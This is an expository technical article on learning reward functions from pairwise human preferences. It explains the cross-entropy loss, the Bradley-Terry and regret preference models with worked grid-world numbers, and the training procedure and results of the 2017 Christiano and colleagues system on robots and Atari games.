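# Learning reward functions from pairwise preferences: the cross-entropy loss and the preference model inside it

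## Background: rewards, segments and comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the program receives after every step, and an engineer normally writes the rule that computes it. Learning from pairwise preferences replaces the written rule with a learned one. A person watches two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. After many such choices, an algorithm looks for the rule that makes those choices most probable, and the program trains on that rule. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) called the fine-tuning of large language models arguably the most impactful use of the method to date.

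"Most probable" is undefined here without a formula for the probability of each choice given the rewards. That formula is the preference model, and much of what the method can learn depends on it.

### A vehicle on a grid

In a simple example, a delivery vehicle moves on a square grid of road cells. The vehicle is the agent, meaning the thing that acts, and its state is the cell it occupies. In every state it has four actions, which are to move north, south, east or west. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move that enters the destination, which gives +50 and ends the trip. A move against the edge of the grid leaves the vehicle in place and still gives −1. Knox and colleagues ran their experiments on a richer version of this world with coins, roadblocks and sheep, in which hitting a sheep gives −50 and ends the trip.

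The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. We write r(s, a, s′) for the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. On the grid, the current state and action determine the next state. On an icy road they might not, and a full description of the task would then need the probability of each possible next state. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of such a task, consists of the states, the actions, those probabilities, the starting states, the reward function and a discount factor (explained below). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always drive towards the destination" and "pick a direction at random" are both policies.

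The return of a trip is the total of its rewards. From a cell three moves away, the direct route brings −1, −1 and +50, a return of 48. Many tasks also have a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which later rewards lose weight at each step:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the same three-move trip is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 50 = 38.6. With γ = 1 there is no discounting.

The discount factor can change which behaviour is best, so two people who agree on every reward but discount differently could send the vehicle to different places. Suppose the destination with reward 50 is ten moves away and a second destination, with reward 20, is two moves away. Without discounting, the far destination is better, with a return of 50 − 9 = 41 compared with 20 − 1 = 19. At γ = 0.9, the near one is better, with a return of 17 compared with about 13.2.

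The state value V\*(s) is the highest expected return (averaged over chance) that any policy can reach from state s. With a single destination and γ = 1 again, a vehicle d moves from the destination must make d − 1 moves with a reward of −1 each before the last move gives a reward of 50, so V\* = 50 − (d − 1). Three moves away, V\* is 48.

The action value Q\*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a now and acting optimally ever after:

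Q\*(s, a) = expected value of r(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′)

A wrong turn from the same cell costs 1 and leaves the vehicle four moves out, where V\* is 47. Its action value is therefore 46. The optimal advantage is the difference between the two quantities:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The wrong turn has an advantage of 46 − 48 = −2, because it loses one point for the wasted move and one for the move that undoes it. The best action in a state has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage.

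| Move, from three cells away | Reward now | V\* of the next cell | Q\* | A\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −1 | 49 | 48 | 0 |
| Against the edge of the grid | −1 | 48 | 47 | −1 |
| Away from the destination | −1 | 47 | 46 | −2 |

All three moves bring the same reward at once. They differ only in where they leave the vehicle.

### Why anyone would learn the reward function

On the grid, writing the reward function takes one line. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), engineers who work on control problems usually take the objective as given and ask whether they can compute the best policy for it. But even a perfect optimiser can produce bad behaviour if the objective is wrong, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write the objective down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues,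 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted.

Even where a reward function is possible in principle, writing one takes a lot of knowledge about the task. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) add in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the designer's choices affect both how well learning progresses and what the agent ends up doing. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) point out in *APRIL* that people can describe what a robot swarm should do as a whole without knowing what reward a single robot should receive.

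An alternative is to show the agent what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's demonstrations. But it needs an expert who can perform the task, and a person cannot easily demonstrate how to walk with a body that has many joints and is shaped nothing like a human's. People can often still judge such behaviour. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, observe that in tasks of this kind it is hard to judge whether a single action was good in isolation, and much easier to judge a stretch of behaviour by its outcome.

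Christiano and colleagues decided against using the person's verdicts directly as the reward, because their agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and nobody can watch all of it. Instead, the person judges a small sample, and a reward function learned from those judgments scores the rest.

The usual reason for asking judges to compare pieces of behaviour, rather than score each one from 1 to 10, is that people find comparisons easier. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) rightly describes this as an assumption behind the popularity of comparisons, though it has some support. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning. Scores also have known problems, which Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Benefits of Diversity*. People use the scale inconsistently, and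 the best items cluster at the maximum score, so their scores no longer distinguish them. However, a score takes one click, while a comparison requires the judge to keep two things in mind, so the same effort tends to yield fewer comparisons than scores.

Fageot and colleagues read most published findings as favouring comparisons over scores, though they know of one study that argues the opposite. In their own simulations, a mixture of both did better than either alone on a fixed budget, at least when the order of the top items mattered most and the algorithm could concentrate its comparisons on those items. The evidence for comparisons is therefore decent but not conclusive. Comparisons also can't show, as scores can, that both options are bad. If two segments both end in a crash, a comparison records only which one was better.

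### Segments and labels

The judge compares two segments. A segment is a short stretch of the agent's behaviour in which states and actions alternate, starting and ending with a state. A segment of n moves therefore contains n actions and n + 1 states. It contains no rewards, because the reward function has yet to be learned.

In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, the segments were video clips one to two seconds long, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Comparing clips was nearly as fast as comparing single states, and the resulting labels were significantly more helpful.

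Any candidate reward function assigns a total to a segment. This is the partial return, the sum of the rewards on the moves within it:

partial return of σ = r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ)

The partial return is partial because it leaves out rewards that come after the segment ends. In the grid world, a two-move segment that ends at the destination has a partial return of −1 + 50 = 49. A two-move segment that takes the vehicle from five cells away to three has a partial return of −2. The reverse drive, from three cells away to five, also has a partial return of −2, although most people would call it worse. The optimal advantages add up to 0 for the approach and −4 for the retreat, so their sum does distinguish the two drives. Anyone fitting a reward function to comparisons has to assume which of these totals, if either, the judge uses.

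The data set is a list of triples (σ₁, σ₂, μ), each containing a first segment, a second segment and a label. The label μ is a pair of numbers that add up to 1. It is (1, 0) if the judge preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if the judge preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) if the judge had no preference. A judge who prefers the approach to the retreat adds the triple (approach, retreat, (1, 0)) to the list. Knox and colleagues assume that both segments in a pair have the same length. They also let judges answer "can't tell" and left those answers out of the data. Christiano and colleagues likewise left out pairs that a judge could not compare.

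A label doesn't show how much better the winner was, because a narrow preference and an overwhelming one are both recorded as (1, 0). Any information the data hold about the size of a preference has to come from how consistently judges choose one option over another. Psychologists were working on how to infer the size of a preference from such choices long before anyone was training agents.

### From handwriting to video clips

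A person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the samples are in perceived quality. He assumed that each sample produces an impression of quality that varies from one look to the next, and he defined the scale so that these impressions follow a normal distribution. The distance between two samples can then be calculated from how often one is preferred to the other. In the simplest case, where all impressions vary equally and independently, a sample preferred 76 per cent of the time lies one standard deviation above the other.

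Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at a similar model in 1952. Bradley's interest came from taste tests, as he recalls in *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982): flavour has no natural measuring scale, and a taster tires quickly, so it helps to serve few samples at a time. The model gives each item i a positive worth πᵢ and sets

probability that i beats j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

In one of Bradley and Terry's examples, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. Their pooled verdicts gave the diets worths of about 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, so a roast from the second diet would beat one from the first with probability 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.25), or 63 per cent. Pooling hid a disagreement, since one judge ranked the first diet lowest and the other ranked it highest. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928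 work on chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently.

In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, which implies that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If a diner orders fish twice as often as beef from a long menu, the diner should also choose fish two times out of three when those are the only dishes. Applied to a pair of options, the axiom gives the Bradley–Terry model, which is why some writers call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. In reward learning, the model usually expresses the probability of choosing one option over another as a logistic function of the difference between their scores.

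In the early 2010s researchers began to show the judge an agent's behaviour. In APRIL, a system by Akrour and colleagues, the agent repeatedly demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked the demonstration against the best one so far, and the algorithm updated its estimate of the expert's preferences and chose the next policy to show. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small test problems, one of them a simulated cancer treatment. Each demonstration was a whole run, whereas *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, published the same year by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used comparisons of short snippets. These were ten steps long in most of their tasks, and both snippets in a pair started from the same state. They inferred the expert's policy directly, without learning a reward function. Their expert was also a program, which compared each snippet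 with a hand-designed target policy and made the normally distributed errors Thurstone had described, so the experiments could not establish how well real people would make such comparisons.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to comparisons made by real people and to deep neural networks. Akrour and colleagues had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. The 2017 system used one network for the policy and others for the reward, and trained them together on Atari games and simulated robots. During training, non-experts compared clips from less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. The system used roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work for less than ten times the human effort, because clips are much shorter than whole runs.

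Wilson and colleagues could start both snippets from the same state because they had a simulator they could reset at will. Christiano and colleagues did not assume such a simulator, so their two clips generally began in different states, and a judge might prefer a clip as much for where it started as for what the agent did.

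## The cross-entropy loss and what it leaves undefined

An algorithm that learns a reward function from comparisons needs a measure of how well each candidate function fits the labels. The usual measure is the likelihood, which is the probability of getting those labels if the candidate were the judge's real reward function. Choosing the candidate with the highest likelihood is called maximum likelihood estimation. Minimizing the cross-entropy loss selects the same candidate and is more convenient.

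### From labels to a loss

Let r̂ be a candidate reward function, and let P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) be the probability, given r̂, that a judge prefers segment σ₁ to segment σ₂. The derivation doesn't depend on how this probability is computed. The likelihood of the judge's label is P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) if the judge chose σ₁, and P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁ | r̂) = 1 − P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) if the judge chose σ₂.

Suppose a candidate reward function gives three observed labels the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the labels are independent, their joint likelihood is the product, 0.36. Labels are independent if, once the reward function is fixed, the outcome of one comparison does not help to predict another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that often fail in practice. For example, a judge who privately likes fast driving will be influenced by that preference in every comparison,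 so one of the judge's labels helps to predict the others.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, so the candidate with the highest likelihood also has the highest log-likelihood, and therefore the lowest negative log-likelihood. For the three labels above, using natural logarithms as we do throughout, the negative log-likelihood is 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.693 = 1.022. The general formula is

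loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁ | r̂)]

where the sum runs over all the triples (σ₁, σ₂, μ) in the data set. The two numbers in the label work as switches. With the label (1, 0), only the first term survives, and with (0, 1), only the second.

The name comes from information theory, where the cross-entropy between a distribution μ and a distribution P is −Σ μᵢ log Pᵢ. A label of (1, 0) puts all its weight on the first segment, so its cross-entropy with the prediction is the negative logarithm of the label's likelihood. Minimising cross-entropy is therefore the same as maximising likelihood. Many implementations divide the sum by the number of labels, which leaves the best candidate unchanged.

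The logarithm is useful in practice because the product of a few thousand probabilities is usually too small for a computer's standard number format. It also affects the result because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, maximising the average probability of the labels is not the same as maximising their average log-probability. Suppose one candidate gives two labels probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.05. The second has the higher average, 0.52 against 0.5, but the first makes the pair of labels about five times as likely (0.25 against 0.0495). The loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A label adds 0.105 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, but 2.303 at probability 0.1 and 4.605 at 0.01.

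A label of (0.5, 0.5) fits less neatly into this derivation. The preference models that Knox and colleagues study give a tie a probability of zero, so strictly speaking a tie has no likelihood under them that could enter the product. The loss instead counts it as half a vote for each segment:

−½ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) − ½ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁ | r̂)

Two ties on the same pair add the same amount to the loss as one label in each direction. The loss from a single tie is lowest, at 0.693, when the model gives each segment a probability of one half, and it grows as the prediction moves away from one half. A tie therefore pulls the fitted reward function towards treating the two segments as equally good.

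### The lowest loss the labels allow

Real judges are inconsistent, so no model can predict every label with certainty, and the loss cannot normally reach zero. To see how low it can go, take a single pair of segments and imagine asking for labels on it without end. Let p be the share of labels that prefer the first segment, with ties counting as half, and let q be the probability that the model gives to that preference. The expected loss per label is

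−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Adding and subtracting p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) splits this into two parts:

expected loss = [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first bracket is the entropy of the true probabilities, which measures how unpredictable the judges are. It doesn't contain q, so the choice of reward function doesn't affect it. The second bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the model's, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. It is never negative, because the logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, so the negative of the divergence is at most (q − p) + ((1 − q) − (1 − p)), which is zero. The divergence is zero only when q = p, so the expected loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the true one.

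Suppose judges prefer the first segment 80 per cent of the time:

| Model's probability q | Entropy | Divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.092 | 0.592 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.044 | 0.545 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.929 |

The value in the top row, 0.693, is the natural logarithm of 2. A model that always predicts a probability of one half has this loss on every label. An average loss well below 0.693 means the model has learned something from the labels. An average close to 0.693 can mean either that the model has learned nothing or that the judges are evenly split. A model can also have a loss above 0.693 and still usually pick the right segment. The model in the bottom row picks the judges' favourite and is right 80 per cent of the time, but its loss is high because its predicted probabilities are far too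 extreme.

With many different pairs, the expected loss averages these terms. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for the Bradley–Terry model and show that each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores reproduces the true probabilities, minimising the expected loss finds those probabilities for the pairs in the data, but the theorem does not guarantee this for pairs that nobody compares. Dependence between labels does not change the minimiser of the expected loss, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. However, dependent labels usually carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

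A set of scores cannot always reproduce the true probabilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences can run in cycles, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose each of these preferences holds 80 per cent of the time and the data cover all three pairs equally. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item one score, and no three scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. It minimizes its loss by giving all three items the same score, which means predicting one half for every pair. Its loss then stays at 0.693 however many labels are collected, while a model that could set each probability separately would reach 0.500.

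Pukdee and colleagues also tested a less extreme case on artificial data. They trained small neural networks on comparisons whose true probabilities either did or did not fit the Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 where the model fitted, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 where it didn't. The learned scores approached the same values in both cases because the experiment was designed to have the same best available scores. More data brought the networks closer to the best Bradley–Terry approximation, but in the second case that approximation still differed from the true probabilities.

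### The missing formula

So far P has only been a symbol. A candidate reward function assigns a number to each move, such as −1 for an ordinary step on the grid, while the loss is calculated from the probability that a person prefers one drive to another. The definition of a reward function does not include a way to turn those numbers into that probability. Knox and colleagues therefore call the loss under-specified until someone defines P.

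Suppose judges ignore the reward function and choose at random, so that P is always one half. The loss is still well defined, but every candidate reward function has a loss of 0.693 per label, so no amount of data can distinguish between them. The labels carry information about the reward function only through the assumed connection between rewards and choices. The loss can be derived in the same way whichever connection we assume. *PILAF* (2025), a paper on which pairs to show judges, defines the same negative log-likelihood for a general family of preference probabilities and treats Bradley–Terry as a special case.

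The standard choice is the one Christiano and colleagues made in 2017. Let R₁ and R₂ be the partial returns of the two segments under the candidate reward function. The probability of preferring the first is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is a two-way softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. It is also the Bradley–Terry formula, with exp(R) as the worth of a segment. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives

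P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))) = logistic(R₁ − R₂)

The softmax and logistic versions are therefore the same model, although papers present it both ways. The logistic version shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the partial returns. If they are equal, the probability that the first segment is preferred is 0.5. If the first segment's return is higher by 1, the probability is 0.731, and if it is higher by 4, the probability is 0.982. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other.

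With this choice, the loss on a label that prefers the first segment becomes

−log logistic(R₁ − R₂) = log(1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

and every quantity in it can be computed from the candidate reward function. Statisticians know this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Rawat identifies it with the binary logit model that economists fit to consumers' choices, with segments of behaviour in place of products.

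The choice has lasted. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents the 2017 formulas as the standard framework, and according to *SP3O* (2026), most existing work assumes that judges' preferences depend only on partial return. But *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats two preference models as mainstream, one based on partial return and the other on regret.

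### One pair of segments under two preference models

The retreat and the approach from the grid world both have a partial return of −2. On a straight road of nine cells with the destination at the western end, the retreat is a drive east, from three cells away to five, and the approach is a drive west, from five cells away to three. Regret measures how far the moves fall short of the best available ones, and it is 4 for the retreat and 0 for the approach. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) uses a pair with the same numbers to contrast the two models.

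Under the partial return model, the probability of preferring the westward drive is logistic(−2 − (−2)) = 0.5, so the loss is 0.693 whichever drive the judge chose. The regret model uses the same logistic function but gives a higher probability to the segment with less regret, so the probability is logistic(4 − 0) = 0.982. The loss is 0.018 if the judge chose the westward drive and 4.018 if the judge chose the eastward one.

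These numbers are for a candidate reward function that puts the destination in the right place. A second candidate puts the +50 at the eastern end and makes the western end an ordinary cell. Both partial returns are still −2, but the eastward drive is now the one with no regret.

| Preference model | Destination according to the candidate | Probability of preferring the westward drive | Loss if the judge chose west | Loss if the judge chose east |
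|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | West | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Partial return | East | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Regret | West | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| Regret | East | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.018 |

Suppose 100 judges compare the two drives and 98 of them choose the westward one. Under the regret model, the total loss is about 9.8 for the candidate with a western destination and about 394 for the one with an eastern destination, so the labels are almost conclusive evidence for the western destination. Under the partial return model, the total is 69.3 for both candidates, so the same labels give no reason to prefer either.

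The partial return model can still fit these labels, but only with a different reward function. If each westward move earned two points more than each eastward move, the partial returns would differ by 4 and the total loss would again be about 9.8. The loss on this pair therefore does not distinguish the two models, although they give different reasons for the judges' choices. Under the regret model, judges prefer the westward drive because the destination lies in the west, whereas under the partial return model they prefer it because driving west is rewarding in itself.

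### Three assumptions inside a preference model

A formula for P combines three assumptions that can be changed separately.

The segment statistic is the number by which the judge is assumed to score a segment. Partial return and regret are two such statistics, and swapping one for the other changed the probability in the example from 0.5 to 0.982. Knox and colleagues (2023) write both models as one formula, in which each segment's score is the sum of some function g over its moves. Setting g to the reward gives the partial return model, and setting it to the optimal advantage gives the regret model. SP3O uses a statistic that falls between the two, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, add one based on how much a segment changes an agent's expected return. Their three models differ only in the statistic, and they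 deliberately leave out irrationality and uncertainty.

The link function turns the difference between two scores into a probability. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, using the logistic curve means assuming that only the difference in reward matters and that larger differences make choices more reliable. Other curves share these assumptions but differ in how quickly reliability grows. Under Thurstone's model, if each impression varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 4 gives a probability of 0.998, compared with 0.982 under the logistic curve. A judge who chose the lower-scoring eastward drive would then add 6.06 to the loss instead of 4.02.

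A link function could also be a step, so that the segment with the higher score always wins. A single label that contradicted a candidate reward function would then have a likelihood of zero, making the loss infinite and ruling out that candidate. The model therefore needs some randomness if real judges supply the labels. The randomness also carries information about how strong a preference is, so a noisy judge sometimes reveals more than a perfectly reliable one, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes.

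The last assumption is about how often judges make mistakes. On the logistic curve, the probability of choosing the lower-scored option approaches zero as the difference in scores grows, but a distracted judge may press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the judge answers at random. This changes a predicted probability of 0.982 to 0.9 × 0.982 + 0.05 = 0.934 and reduces the loss on a label that contradicts the prediction from 4.02 to 2.72, so a single mistake distorts the reward function less.

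The line between the link function and the account of errors is partly a convention, since a logistic curve mixed with random answers is itself a curve from differences to probabilities. The distinction is still useful because it separates inconsistency that shrinks as the choice gets easier from mistakes that don't. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated judges along these lines in *B-Pref* to test learning algorithms. One setting gives more weight to the last moves of a segment, which changes the statistic. Another controls how reliably the judge picks the higher score, from chance to complete consistency. Further settings control the probability of reversing an answer by mistake, the difference in scores below which the judge declares a tie, and the score that at least one segment must reach for the judge to answer.

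## Training a neural network on segment comparisons

Once a preference model turns rewards into probabilities, a computer can lower the loss step by step, and the candidate reward function can be a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights. Getting useful clips is harder. An untrained agent acts mostly at random, so comparing its clips gives little information about what the judge wants, and training it to do better requires the reward function that nobody has learned yet. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by training the agent and the reward function together. As the agent's behaviour improved, its clips became more informative, and the new labels improved the reward function.

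### The procedure

The 2017 system has a policy network, three reward networks whose outputs it averages, and a list of labelled pairs. It begins with two preparatory steps:

1. Run the untrained policy, cut its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds, and ask a person to compare pairs of them. This first batch was 500 pairs in the Atari games and a quarter of all pairs in the robot tasks.
2. Fit the reward networks to these labels. In the Atari games this took 200 passes before the agent began to learn, because an agent that trains on an untrained reward network can pick up a bad policy and never recover.

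Three processes then run at the same time:

3. The policy acts. The reward networks assign a reward to every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total.
4. The system cuts recent behaviour into clips, draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and shows the judge those on which the three reward networks disagree most. Each usable answer adds a triple (σ₁, σ₂, μ) to the list.
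5. An optimiser keeps adjusting the reward networks to lower the cross-entropy loss on the list, and step 3 uses the latest version.

The agent keeps training while the judge compares segments. In the robot tasks, the labelling rate after T steps was proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), so it had halved after two million steps and fallen to a quarter after six million. This schedule gives the agent a decent reward function early on and still leaves some labels for behaviour that appears later. In the Atari games, the optimiser used only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones had enough influence.

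Because the reward function changes while the agent learns from it, Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which cope fairly well with such changes. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, alternated between training and labelling. They used deep Q-learning, which learns from stored experience. Their system computed rewards from the reward network when needed instead of storing them with that experience. They reported comparable success, so the method does not depend on one type of learning algorithm.

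### The gradient of the loss

Take a label that prefers the first segment. Let z = R₁ − R₂ be the difference between the partial returns, and let P = logistic(z) be the probability that the model gave to this label. The loss L is −log P. The slope of the logistic curve at z is P(1 − P), so by the chain rule

dL/dz = −(1/P) × P(1 − P) = −(1 − P)

Each partial return is a plain sum. Raising the reward of one step in the preferred segment therefore raises z by the same amount, and raising the reward of one step in the other segment lowers z by the same amount. This gives

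∂L/∂r̂ = −(1 − P) for every step of the preferred segment

∂L/∂r̂ = +(1 − P) for every step of the other segment

Gradient descent pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the preferred segment and pushes down that of every step in the other. Each push has the same size, 1 − P, regardless of where the step falls in the segment. If a segment ends in a crash, the uneventful steps just before the crash get the same push as the crash itself.

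The force depends on how surprising the label is. If the model gave the two segments equal probability, the force is 0.5. If it gave the judge's choice a probability of 0.982, the force is only 0.018. If it gave the judge's choice a probability of 0.018, the force is 0.982, or 0.24 with the 2017 system's allowance for random answers. For a tie, the force on the first segment is 0.5 − P, where P is the predicted probability that the judge prefers it, so the force is downwards if the model favoured that segment.

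*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) replaces gradient descent with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate one observation at a time. The update depends on the slope of P itself, P(1 − P), which peaks at 0.25 when the two segments look equally good and approaches zero as the prediction becomes more confident. A label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore barely changes the network, whereas the logarithm in the cross-entropy loss gives such a label the largest effect of all.

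### From labels on clips to rewards on steps

The judge only says which segment is better, so it takes many labels to work out which moments in a segment were good. Suppose a reward function has three values to learn, for collecting a coin, driving along plain road and bumping into the edge of the grid. All three start at zero, so P = 0.5 for every pair. For each comparison, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to each value is then 0.5 × (the number of corresponding moves in the preferred segment − the number in the other).

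| Comparison | Coin | Plain road | Bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, bump, road preferred to road, road, road | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Coin, road, road preferred to coin, bump, road | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Road, road, road preferred to bump, road, road | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first comparison, the bump wrongly gets credit because it happened in the same clip as a coin. The other two comparisons correct this, and the totals put the three moves in the right order. This works only if the clips vary. If every coin in the data came with a bump, no number of labels could show which of the two the judge liked.

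A neural network has no separate value for each kind of move. With weights θ, the gradient is

∇L = −(1 − P) × [sum of ∇r̂ over the preferred segment − sum of ∇r̂ over the other segment]

where ∇r̂ is the direction in weight space that most increases the reward of a given step. Steps that look alike share most of that direction, so a label on one clip also changes the rewards of similar moments that nobody has labelled.

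Ibarz and colleagues tested this by comparing learned rewards with Atari scores. When a program labelled the comparisons using the game score, the learned rewards agreed with the scores reasonably well in most games. Human labels produced a coarser reward in Q\*bert, where the player scores by changing the colour of tiles. Over 25 steps, the learned reward did not distinguish changing one tile from changing two, but over 1,000 steps it followed the score well. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from human labels failed, partly because the judges penalised dying and the game score does not.

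The learned reward can also arrive earlier than the real one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the original experiments, includes animations of Breakout and Pong in which the predicted reward rises before a point is scored. If a move usually comes just before a point, the two tend to appear in the same preferred clips, so the model assigns some of the reward to the move. This is an error if the aim is to recover the scoring rule, but it can help the agent by rewarding it sooner.

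### Keeping the reward networks usable

A few hundred labels are very little data for a neural network. If the labels never contradict each other, as in the coin example, 1 − P never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart without limit. Christiano and colleagues counter this with ℓ₂ regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. They adjust the penalty to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio means the network is memorising labels, and a ratio close to 1 suggests the penalty is so strong that the network learns less than it could. In the Atari games they also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

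The three reward networks form an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task whose predictions can differ. Each network trains on its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the full list of triples and equal to it in size. Such a sample repeats some triples and misses about 1/e of them, or 37 per cent. The held-out share for each network is also 1/e, presumably because the held-out triples are the ones its sample missed.

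The system normalises each network's output before averaging. Adding 10 to the reward of every step leaves the loss unchanged because both segments in a pair gain the same amount. The labels therefore do not determine the zero point. Christiano and colleagues set the mean to zero and removed variable-length episodes, in which the zero point can affect behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to scale. They set the standard deviation to 1 in the robot tasks and 0.05 in the Atari games.

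The system also uses disagreement between the networks to choose which pairs to show the judge. If three networks give the first segment probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.107, and at least one network will be badly wrong whichever segment the judge prefers. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero and the system skips the pair. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation and wrote that, ideally, the system would choose each query by the expected value of the information it provides.

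### Results on robots and Atari games

The eight robot tasks ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo and included balancing a pole and making a four-legged "ant" walk. The researchers gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and told them to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only what they saw in the clips. For comparison, the researchers also trained some agents on labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and others on the true reward itself.

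With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 labels from the program, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they did clearly better. The judges there had instructions to prefer an ant that stood upright, which proved useful guidance. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five, so small differences mean little. One of the researchers did the labelling for two of the eight tasks.

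The seven Atari games were harder, and the human judges gave 5,500 labels in each. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward networks could not use it. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 labels from the program were enough to match or come close to training on the true score. In Seaquest and Q\*bert the agent learned more slowly but nearly caught up. In Space Invaders and Breakout it improved considerably but did not catch up. Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40 per cent fewer labels from the program. With human labels the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Human labels worked best in Enduro, a racing game in which an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes anyone. The judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent outperformed the same algorithm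 trained on the score.

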